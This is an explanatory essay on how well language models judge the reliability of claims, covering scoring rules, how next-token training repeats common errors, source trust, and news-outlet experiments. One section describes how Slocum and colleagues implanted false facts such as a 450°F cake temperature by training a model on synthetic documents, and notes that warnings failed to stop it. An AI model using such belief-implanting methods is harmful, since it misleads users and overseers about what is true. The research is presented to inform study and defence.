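# Can Language Models Judge the Reliability of Human Claims?

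## What it means to judge a claim, and how such judgements are scored

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from text that people wrote, including textbooks and court records but also rumours, advertisements and studies whose findings later failed to hold up. People now ask these models to check news stories, assess research and forecast events, all of which involve judging claims. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Its reliability is how likely it is to be true, or to hold up when someone tests it again. Research on how well models judge reliability draws on the work of philosophers, who have long debated what it takes to track the truth, and meteorologists, who worked out how to score a stated probability.

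### One claim, several questions

Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010), in *Power Posing*, reported that a person's posture can change their hormones. They randomly assigned 42 people to hold either two expansive "high-power" poses or two hunched "low-power" poses for a minute each, and took saliva samples before and about 17 minutes after. Testosterone rose in the high-power group and fell in the low-power group, while cortisol, a stress hormone, fell in the high-power group and rose in the low-power group. In the high-power group, 86% staked $2 on a fifty-fifty bet, compared with 60% of the low-power group. The high-power group also said they felt more powerful. A New York Times columnist repeated the hormone result, and Cuddy's TED talk on the subject had 37 million views by the time The Chronicle of Higher Education revisited the affair.

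The claim that two minutes in a power pose raises testosterone is probably false. The Chronicle recounts that a team in Zurich ran a similar experiment on 200 people and found no change in either hormone and no greater willingness to take risks. Carney later disowned the original finding, pointing out that participants had given the second saliva sample after learning whether they had won the bet, and winning can itself raise testosterone. *Power Posing*, a teaching chapter by von Götz and Brohmer, describes a 2022 analysis of 88 studies and 9,779 participants, which found that posture affects how powerful people say they feel but has no reliable effect on physiology. Participants may just be saying what they guess the experimenters hope to hear. Cuddy disputes that critics debunked the idea, and the pooled data give her some support on reported feelings. A judge who calls every claim about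 power posing "debunked" would therefore be partly wrong.

Whether the finding will replicate, meaning whether the same claim holds up on new data, is a different question. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated the chance that a published result comes out statistically significant again, in the same direction, when someone repeats the study at the same size. They worked from p-values. A p-value of 0.05 means that a result at least this strong would turn up 5% of the time if there were no effect at all, and by convention it is the line for calling a finding significant. In experimental economics, a finding right on that line has a one-in-four chance of replicating. Yet Vu and Faridani put the probability that the true effect is close to zero at only 16%, and a failed replication lifts it to just 21%. A judge could therefore say of one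 and the same finding that it probably will not replicate and that there is probably something in it, and be right both times. (The testosterone result only just cleared the 0.05 line.)

The reader might ask instead whether the source is trustworthy. The power posing claim came from researchers at Columbia and Harvard and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, so its source looked trustworthy. A good record makes a source's claims more likely to be true in general, but it cannot settle whether a particular claim is true. The reader might also ask whether the claim is worth knowing, which depends on what follows if it is true. The lead researcher in Zurich studied power posing because she thought posture might help close gender gaps in risk-taking. A claim can be worth testing for such reasons even when it is doubtful, while many true claims are not worth anyone's time.

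### How a language model gives a judgement

Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and feed it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training then slightly adjusts the values so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage plausibly. When given a question, a base model may answer it, or may add more questions as if continuing an exam paper. Developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good answers, human ratings of its answers, or automatic rewards, such as a reward for reaching the right result in a mathematics problem.

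A researcher can get a verdict on a claim from a language model in several ways. One is to ask for a label, such as "true" or "false". Labels are easy to mark but leave out how confident the model is. Li, Li and Cong (2026) note in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* that probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 amount to the same yes-or-no prediction while expressing very different confidence. The researcher can instead ask the model to write a probability, such as "70%", or calculate one from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. If the prompt ends with "True or false?" and the model gives "True" a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.20, with the remainder spread over other tokens, the implied probability that the claim is true is 0.60 out of 0.80, or 0.75.

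These methods can disagree. A written "70%" is text that the model has learned to produce, and the same model may assign quite a different probability to the token "True". Any result about what a model "believes" therefore depends on how the researchers asked.

### Tracking the truth

A judge can be right for bad reasons. The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to say what is missing in such cases, and Oxford Bibliographies gives his analysis in outline. A person who knows something has a true belief, and the belief also tracks the truth, which takes two further conditions:

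- if the claim were false, the person would not believe it (philosophers call this sensitivity);
- if the claim were true, the person would believe it (adherence).

A belief can be right without tracking the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives an example from Dharmottara, an eighth-century Indian philosopher. Travellers in the heat see a mirage and believe there is water ahead. When they reach the spot, there happens to be water under a rock. Their belief was right, but they would have believed the same thing if the ground had been dry, because the mirage would have looked the same.

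A judge who repeats common opinion is often in the travellers' position. If ninety of a hundred widely believed claims are true, this judge calls all hundred true and is right 90% of the time, but its verdicts can't be used to tell the true claims from the false ones. It also rejects claims that are true but unpopular. In 2012 it would have endorsed the power-pose claim because of the journal article, the newspaper column and the talk, all of which would have read the same whether or not posture affects testosterone.

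A judge that repeats common opinion can still track the truth indirectly. If France moved its capital, people would write about the new one, and the judge's answer would change accordingly. This fails only for claims where opinion does not follow the facts, which are also the claims where an independent judge would be most useful. Truth-tracking in the demanding sense means that a judge's verdicts would change if the truth changed, even if common opinion did not.

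Most epistemologists reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with the example of George, who can see and use his hands. If he had lost them, he would notice, so he knows he has hands. But if he were handless and a demon were deceiving him, he would still believe there was no demon, so on Nozick's condition he does not know that he is not a handless victim of one. Few philosophers accept both conclusions. The objection has little force for grading a judge, because we can ask whether a language model's verdicts would change if the facts did without deciding whether it "knows" anything.

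The conditions are hard to test in practice because they concern what would have happened if one fact had been different, which nobody can observe. Researchers can instead collect claims on which opinion differs from the truth and check which of the two the judge follows. To do this, they need a way to establish the truth that does not rely on opinion.

### Four kinds of ground truth

Ground truth is whatever a study uses as the right answer. The most common kind is a human label, such as a fact-checker's verdict or an expert's rating. People can label almost any claim fairly quickly, but measuring agreement with their labels cannot identify a judge who is better than the labellers. Suppose the labellers are right about 90 claims in 100. A perfect judge agrees with them only on those 90, and so scores 90. A judge who repeats all of the labellers' mistakes scores 100, and nothing in the study's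 data would show that this judge is the worse one.

Scoring judgements against later outcomes avoids that ceiling, because events settle the question regardless of what the crowd thought, and a model can score higher than the crowd. Li and colleagues took 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and gave six models only the question, with no ability to search. This method works only for claims about the future, and only if the model's training data doesn't contain the answer, which is hard to guarantee. Li and colleagues counted questions as new if they resolved on or after 30 June 2025, but by the cutoff dates they list, the training data of three of their four Claude models extend past that day, in one case to January 2026.

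Testing a scientific finding requires new data from a replication. A replication, too, can prove the experts wrong, but it is expensive, and a single result is noisy. By Vu and Faridani's figures, replications of many findings with a real effect behind them are more likely to fail than succeed. Even a judge with perfect knowledge of the truth would therefore mispredict a good share of replications.

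When a mathematician or a machine writes a proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step. If the proof passes, the theorem holds regardless of who doubted it, so the verdict has no noise. The formal statement may still fail to capture what people meant by the informal one. The method works for mathematics and parts of computer science, but not for empirical claims such as those about testosterone.

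### Scoring a stated probability

The Brier score is the usual way to score a judge who gives probabilities. It is the average, over all N claims, of the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A judge who is certain and always right scores 0, and one who gives every claim a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25, whether the claims are true or false. Some authors add up the squared gaps for both answers, "true" and "false", which doubles every score. Merkle and Hartman (2018) do this in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, so a judge who always says 0.5 scores 0.5 on their scale.

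Squaring the error gives judges a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a judge believes a claim is true with probability q but reports p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The judge can't change the second term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so the judge does best by reporting q. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines the term using rewards. A rule is proper if no other forecast gets a higher reward on average than the forecaster's honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast gets a lower reward. The Brier score is strictly proper, which is also why developers can build training rewards from it.

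Many reasonable-looking rules fail the test. One example is a penalty equal to the absolute difference between p and o, rather than its square. A judge who believes the probability is 0.8 can expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 0.8 but only 0.20 for saying 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

A single number hides two different skills. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the claims given 70%, 70% turn out true. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score so that both become visible:

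Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the set of claims. If a share b of the claims is true, uncertainty equals b(1 − b), the score a judge would get by giving every claim the probability b. The other two terms require grouping the claims by the probability the judge gave them. Resolution, which measures discrimination, is the squared difference between the share of true claims in each group and the share in the whole set, averaged over all claims. Calibration error is the squared difference between each group's stated probability and its share of true claims, averaged in the same way. Murphy called calibration error "reliability", which can be confused with the reliability of a claim.

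Three hypothetical judges estimate the probability that each of 100 claims is true. Half of the claims are true. Judge A gives every claim 0.5. Judge B gives 0.8 to 50 claims, of which 40 are true, and 0.2 to the other 50, of which 10 are true. Judge C splits the claims into the same two groups as B but gives 1 to the first group and 0 to the second.

| Judge | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
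|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B: 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| C: 1 or 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

A is perfectly calibrated but useless. B and C have the same resolution, because both divide the claims into a group that is 80% true and a group that is 20% true. Each of these proportions is 0.3 away from the overall proportion of 0.5, and 0.3 squared is 0.09. Overconfidence adds 0.04 to C's penalty, since C assigns 1 where 0.8 was right and 0 where 0.2 was. A direct count gives the same total for C, which is wrong on 20 of the 100 claims and receives a full penalty point for each, an average of 0.20 per claim.

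C's error is easy to correct. Anyone who has seen its record can read each 1 as 0.8 and each 0 as 0.2, which makes C's judgements the same as B's. A's judgements can't be corrected this way because A has not distinguished any claim from any other. Poor discrimination is therefore a sign that a model lacks useful information, while poor calibration alone is weak evidence either way.

A score of 0.25 is a fair baseline only when about half the claims are true. In the later set of questions that Li and colleagues used, outcomes were uneven enough that always guessing the base rate would score 0.216. The smallest model they tested scored 0.234, which is better than 0.25 but worse than guessing the base rate. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The comparison slightly favors the base-rate guess, because it uses the exact share of questions that resolved to yes, which no forecaster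 knows beforehand.

Correcting C also assumes that the next batch of claims will resemble the last, which was not the case in a recent contest. In 2025 the Center for Open Science (COS) invited teams to build automated methods that predict which findings in the social and behavioural sciences will replicate. Every team's best method beat 0.25 in the second round, but only 8 of 15 did in the third, although uncertainty was almost unchanged (0.247 in the second round and 0.249 in the third). Discrimination was somewhat worse. In the third round, 61% of the claims in the top fifth by confidence replicated and 29% of those in the bottom fifth, compared with 78% and 33% in the second. COS suspects that poorer calibration contributed more to the drop in performance. Teams had learned from rounds in which 52% and 55% of claims replicated, but the third round covered a different field of research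 and only 46% did, so the claims that the methods were most confident about replicated much less often than predicted. The third round had only 41 claims, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

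## What a model learns about truth from predicting text

Developers train base models with a proper scoring rule, but the rule scores how well the model predicts the next token, not whether the text is true. At each position, the penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

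### Why the best predictor repeats common errors

Suppose 1,000 training texts ask whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which it is not. In 700 of them the next word is "Yes", in 300 it is "No", and nothing else in the texts hints at which is coming. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of p, its average loss is

average loss = −0.7 × ln(p) − 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

This loss is lowest where 0.7/p equals 0.3/(1 − p), which happens at p = 0.7 and gives a loss of 0.61. A model that put 99% on the true answer would average 3.23, because its loss would be very high on the 700 texts where the answer is "Yes". Training therefore pushes the model towards giving the falsehood 70%, which matches how often people write it, and would push just as hard if the wall really were visible.

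Experiments confirm that frequency shapes what a model later favours. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes one that further trained a model on sentences about 50 pairs of fictional people, with 40 sentences per person. Changing only how often each person appeared alongside a given fact could change which person in a pair the model later preferred.

But the Great Wall example assumes that all the wrong texts give the same wrong answer and that nothing in the surrounding words shows who is answering. Real text often violates both assumptions, which can make a model more likely to predict the true answer.

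### When errors scatter

If 40 texts get a sum right and 60 get it wrong, and the wrong texts are split evenly among twelve answers, each wrong answer appears five times. Using only these counts, the best predictor gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each wrong answer 5%, so its most likely answer is correct even though most of the texts are wrong.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether training favours correct answers for reasons other than their frequency. In the main experiment, Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus (a body of training text), the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they followed a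 single false rule for each type of problem (coherent errors). Right and wrong solutions were equally common and had the same format, so the models could not use frequency or style to tell them apart.

For each problem Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written, 12 on average in the random-error corpus, and calculated the correct solution's share of the probability:

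share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(false) over all the possible false solutions)

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text gives half of this probability to the correct solution and half to the wrong ones combined, however many there are. The null value for the correct solution's share is therefore 50%, the share expected if the model has no preference. The table also gives pair accuracy, an older measure of how often a model rates the correct solution above a single wrong one.

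| Model size (adjustable values) | Share against random errors | Pair accuracy against random errors | Share against coherent errors of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

In the model with 86 million adjustable values, or parameters, the correct solution received 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random. All four training runs came out clearly above 50%, and a second corpus with a different error generator gave 59.4%, so the preference for correct solutions is real but modest. In the second corpus, it was already visible at 12 million parameters. Small models put some probability on solutions that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't mean that they favoured errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related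 corpus with no false rule, the correct answer received 99.7% in the largest model but only 64.1% in the smallest.

Models of every size showed no preference for correct solutions over the main coherent errors. The correct solutions' shares were a little under 50% even before Krestnikov restricted the comparison to solutions of equal length, because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average and shorter strings get more probability. The exception was a false rule of a different design, which corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution had a 55.6% share against this rule in the largest model. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the exception.

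### Why comparing pairs overstated the effect

The 86-million-parameter model's pair accuracy was 37.4 points above 50%, while its share was 9.0 points above, so the older measure, pair accuracy, made the model's preference for correct solutions look about four times as large. Much of the difference comes from the counting effect shown in the example of the sum. A model that has not memorised which error went with which problem spreads its probability for errors over all the possible ones, so the correct solution easily beats any single error.

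The explanation in the paper's title failed because of the same problem. Predicting text well amounts to compressing it well, and Krestnikov had reasoned that a model might favour the truth because it takes less space to store. A model can learn one correct method for many problems, but it has to memorise each random error separately. A coherent false system can be as compact as the truth, so compression would not favour the truth over it. If this explanation is right, the preference for the truth should grow as the false system becomes more complicated.

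At first, a model's preference for correct answers appeared to depend on how much it had to store. Pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79% when the corpus drew its errors from two false rules instead of one. But the correct answer's share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so pair accuracy rose because the false probability was split between two answers. Krestnikov then tried a single false rule that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. In the largest model, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against only the false answer in the corpus. It did not rise when measured against every answer the rule could have produced, and ended at 51.3%. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that preference depends on how much there is to store, and now presents compression as the idea that motivated the experiments, not as a mechanism they demonstrated.

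The share did change with whether a model could predict which error was coming. Krestnikov tested this on larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and scored them against the same kind of list of possible errors, about 17 per problem. The corpora differed only in how errors were chosen from the list. When the choice was random, the correct answer's share was between 54.5% and 56.8%. In another corpus, the choice depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, so a model could learn, for example, to add 4 to the product whenever that number ended in 7. There the share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was just under 50%.

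A share below 50% does not show that the models had adopted the false rule. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still had a 65% share when compared only with the false answer that the rule selected. The overall share fell below 50% because the model also put probability on the other errors in the list. Krestnikov's data cannot show whether the models moved towards the false system or simply became less sure of the right answer.

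The mix of right and wrong texts matters much more when the errors are coherent. When the text contained four random errors for every correct solution, the model gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, above its 20% share of the text. When 60% of the solutions followed a coherent false rule, the model rated the false solution higher in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, that rose to 90% of pairs.

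Some human errors, such as misremembered dates and typing slips, differ from one text to the next, so a model can learn the truth despite them. Coherent errors, such as a popular myth or a series of findings that all rest on the same flawed method, can be harder for a model to tell from the truth. Krestnikov found a similar weakness in ordinary prose by consistently swapping names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs rated the original higher in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs.

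Most human falsehoods are less thorough than that swap. The myth about the Great Wall leaves other texts unchanged, including those on how wide the wall is, how far away the Moon is and what the eye can see at a distance. Those texts are consistent with one another but not with the myth. A large model that has learned how such facts connect may therefore have grounds that Krestnikov's models lacked for doubting the myth. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from much more varied text.

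### What the context shows about the writer

The Great Wall example also assumed that nothing in the text shows who is answering. If the question appears in an astronomy textbook, the share of texts that continue with "Yes" may be 5% instead of 70%, and the best predictor's probability falls accordingly. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that writers who tend to be right share features, such as a formal style, and that a model can use these features to group them into a truthful "persona". The model can then predict true statements from any writer who resembles them, even on subjects it has never seen that writer discuss.

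They tested the theory by training a small model only on equations. Each equation began with a label for its writer and used an invented operator that had a right and a wrong meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the data, some writers were right at least 80% of the time about every operator, and others at most 20% of the time. When a new writer used three operators correctly, the model predicted that the writer would use a fourth correctly too. In the other version, each writer who covered all four operators was right about only two, so there was no consistently truthful group among them. The model's predictions for the new writers then followed no clear pattern, and it even predicted wrong answers from the most truthful of them. Both versions contained right answers to learn from, but these helped the model with unfamiliar cases only when the same writers tended to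 be right about every operator.

In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans released TruthfulQA, a set of questions that measures how often language models repeat human misconceptions. Models are trained to predict human text, which suggests that better predictors should repeat popular errors more faithfully. In the first tests on TruthfulQA, larger models were indeed generally less truthful, but in 2022 Wei, Tay and Le found that the trend reversed at still larger sizes.

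Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 20%. According to an automatic grader, its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers to the same questions cut that share to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia questions did not raise it. The facts in the training questions did not reveal the answers to the test questions, so Alpaca had probably learned to answer as a truthful writer would. Some of the gain may have come from a shortcut, since "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. Human graders saw a smaller rise, from 32% to 58%. On 83 misconceptions from another collection, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

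The equation model may explain how so little training could have such a large effect. Before the model answered, Joshi and colleagues could read both the right and the wrong answer from its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If large models work the same way, post-training may only have to change which answer comes out. The result also means that a model could compute the truth and still output what a person would say, which makes human approval a risky training signal.

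Recent assistants do well when researchers test them on misconceptions. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a score of about 85 on TruthfulQA for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model could use retrieved documents to revise its answers, so the score doesn't show how well it would do unaided. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on the answers.

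*MRI-Eval* (2026) includes ten questions about misconceptions in magnetic resonance imaging. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all ten correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got nine each, and the older Llama 3.3 70B got eight. Ten questions are too few to rank the models or to say much about misconceptions in general. But all four models that made a mistake missed the same question. A coherent error in their training text would produce that pattern, but so could a badly worded question.

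### Learning which sources to believe

If a model can tell from context that a writer is truthful, it might also learn during training which sources are reliable, and then learn more from them. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) gave an early demonstration with GPT-3. The researchers trained the model on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots, with two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, describing each one differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unattributed descriptions that matched one outlet's version, which showed which outlet was right. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

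The model gave TechNews's version for 98% of the remaining chatbots when TechNews had always been right about the first 40, for 92% when TechNews had been right 75% of the time, and for 60% when both outlets had been right equally often. A model that assigned TechNews's version a 75% probability and then gave the more likely answer would also choose that version nearly every time, so the result is consistent with ordinary text prediction. The model only had to recall a description. Early attempts to make it behave like the chatbot that the more reliable outlet had described were inconclusive.

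In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) looked for a change in how a model learns from new text. They replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. Definitions linked each alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, while questions and answers gave facts about the alias, such as that xyz was a queen. Every definition began with one of two random strings, the first if it agreed with the questions and answers and the second if it didn't.

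In a second stage, the model saw new definitions, each beginning with one of the two strings, but no questions and answers about the new aliases. Its answers to later questions showed that it had absorbed more from the definitions that began with the reliable string. The strings had no meaning of their own, so the difference must have come from the first stage. The effect was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size.

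It also disappeared under some changes in word order. When asked more directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions that began with a string it had never seen than with those that began with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this, although the model did better with the reliable string when they merged the two stages of training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both teams' findings as a kind of inference to an explanation. On this reading, the model has seen which source's statements agree with other text, and it infers that the source is reliable because that would explain the agreement.

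In these experiments a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the rest of the training text. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people, each version in a different style. The model assigned a higher probability to the newspaper-style version than to the novel-style one in 64% of tests, and favored correct spelling over poor spelling in about 60%. These preferences look sensible, since newspapers are more often right than novels about when and where people were born. The study also tests what happens when the rest of the training text agrees with the less trustworthy style.

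But the researchers could remove these preferences. For some of the people, they added biographies in a neutral style that agreed with either the newspaper version or the novel version. When these supported both styles equally, the model's preference for newspapers disappeared for the remaining people too. When nine in ten supported the novels, the model came to favour novels. The model seems to favour styles that agree with the majority, so it would favour a source less for correctly contradicting a widespread error. Li and colleagues tested only further training on invented biographies, not whether the original training on web text creates preferences in the same way.

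Ordinary training also makes it hard for models to compare sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, points out that models often see only one document at a time during training. It suggests adding each document's origin, such as its web domain, to the training text. Several teams have done this, but only with small models that lack modern post-training.

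### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked how far text alone can change what a model treats as true. They chose 24 false facts of varying plausibility, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) and that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true and had another model turn this into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. In most tests they implanted one fact at a time.

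A model could learn to recite a sentence without using it anywhere else, so the researchers measured belief in several ways. They gave the model tasks in which the implanted fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They told it that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They had a second model argue against the implanted fact over four rounds of conversation. They trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations, then applied it to the implanted facts.

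Most of the implanted facts passed most of these tests. The model used them in tasks and defended them in debate, and the classifier usually labelled the implanted claim true and the real fact false. Another model, trained to reason at length before answering, was no more likely to reject the false facts when it reasoned for longer. In one case it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. When the researchers instead put the false fact in a model's instructions, the model used it in tasks but often abandoned it under pressure.

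The model's answers about the temperature for baking cakes changed with the text, even though the real temperature stayed the same. We would expect this of a judge that doesn't track the truth independently of what people write. However, the experiment supplied thousands of new documents for the false claim and none to rebut it, whereas false claims on the web usually appear alongside corrections.

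Existing knowledge did offer some protection. False claims that contradicted basic science or history, such as the false law of gravity, were the hardest to implant and the easiest to remove. A model trained on the false law used it to solve physics problems, yet could spot the error when asked what was wrong with a text that stated it. The probability a model gave to a false answer before training was a good predictor of how well the implant would work. This fits the idea that a claim's connections to other facts help a model resist it, and it suggests that models are most likely to absorb plausible falsehoods. A stricter classifier, which the researchers built to detect implanted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed many of the most plausible.

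Slocum and colleagues also varied how trustworthy the documents looked. Attributing the claims to famous people and institutions, to fictional ones or to nobody made little difference. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened belief somewhat on some tests. Belief increased most when the documents stated the false fact clearly and agreed with the description of the invented world. Other experiments suggest that models learn which sources to believe, but the sources in those experiments contradicted each other, so a model could find out which one agreed with other text. Slocum's documents did not contradict each other, which may explain the different result.

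Warning the model that the documents were false had surprisingly little effect. The researchers opened every document with a statement that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. Both warnings weakened belief in the most blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. The model understood the warnings, since it could recognise them and identify the documents as false when asked. But disbelieving a document does not itself lower the training loss. The model still has to predict the false sentences that follow the warning, and whatever makes them more probable can carry over to texts without a warning.

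The researchers did stop the model from adopting the false facts when they trained it on conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with an instruction that listed the false facts, labeled them as false and told the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers later removed the instruction, the model answered truthfully. Putting the same kind of instruction at the top of ordinary documents weakened the model's belief in the false facts but did not reliably prevent it. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the conversations changed how the model answers when playing a role, but not how it usually answers. That would fit Joshi's theory of personas, in which a model can learn what an unreliable speaker would say without saying it by default.

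## How models weigh the source of a claim

A model may learn in training which sources to believe, but users also give it new ones. A search tool returns pages from outlets of very different quality, and those pages may contradict one another or the answer the model would have given without them. The model is then in much the same position as a layperson listening to two experts who disagree.

### Goldman's novice

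The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over another while remaining a novice. The difficulty is that only another expert can check most of what the experts say. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use instead:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals;
- whether other experts agree with them;
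- how other experts rate their competence, including through formal qualifications;
- signs of interests or biases;
- the experts' track records.

A novice who can't follow an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does, although a polished speaker can create the same impression. An expert's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites an analysis of published cancer drug studies in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

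He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone can eventually check some claims that only experts can judge today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Critics reply that applying such tests well itself requires expertise.

Goldman also warns against simply counting the experts on each side. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. Bayes' rule makes this precise. When expert X endorses a claim, the novice should multiply the odds that it is true by how much likelier X was to endorse it if true than if false. When expert Y then agrees, the novice should multiply the odds again, by

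P(Y agrees, given that X endorsed the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X endorsed the claim and it is false)

If Y blindly follows X, Y will agree with X's claim whether it is true or false, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. The same goes if Y agrees with X 40% of the time regardless of the truth. Y's agreement is evidence for the claim only if Y would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false, either because Y investigated separately or because Y examined X's reasons critically.

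Suppose two experts, X and Y, each endorse 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A novice who thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true should raise that to 80% after X endorses it. If Y endorses it independently, the novice should raise it to 94%, but if Y copied X, it should stay at 80%.

### Claims from real news outlets

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials. In each trial, they asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973, and recorded its answer. They then told the model that a named news outlet had given a particular figure, asked again, and recorded the revised answer.

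The researchers produced the outlet's figure by multiplying the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, so four of the five versions were wrong. They used 132 outlets, with reliability scores that combine several existing sets of ratings, and chose equal numbers from each combination of reliability (high or low) and popularity (high, medium or low). They then calculated two quantities for each trial:

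update = |first answer − revised answer|

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |outlet's figure − truth|

A claim's improvement is how much closer its figure is to the truth than the model's first answer. If the truth is 40 and the model first says 60, a figure of 40 has an improvement of 20 and a figure of 120 has an improvement of −60. Source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the model's update and the outlet's reliability, and truth discernment is the same correlation with improvement in place of reliability. Both run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, 93% agreed that a model should update more for reliable sources, and 93% agreed that it should update more for claims that bring it closer to the truth.

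The models hardly distinguished between outlets, and source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model. When Ashkinaze and colleagues compared trials with the same question and the same figure, the more reliable outlet produced the larger update 51% or 52% of the time. That slightly understates how often the models favored the more reliable outlet, because ties count as half and models left their answer unchanged in nearly half of all trials. Popularity had about twice the influence of reliability, though both correlations were very small (0.07 and 0.03). The researchers suspect that models learn to treat popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness.

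Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. Across all trials, models with a wrong first answer moved away from the truth about as often as towards it (22.1% and 21.3% of trials). Models made better use of outside claims on subjects where their first answers were accurate, so a search tool may help least on subjects a model knows poorly.

Newer and larger models generally had better truth discernment and kept a correct first answer more often, which GPT-5 did 92% of the time. Source discernment showed no such trend, and it declined from GPT-4o to GPT-5, the newest model in the study. Weaker source discernment would not have made the models less accurate in the experiment, because the researchers assigned figures to outlets without regard to reliability. It would make them less accurate outside the experiment, where better outlets are right more often.

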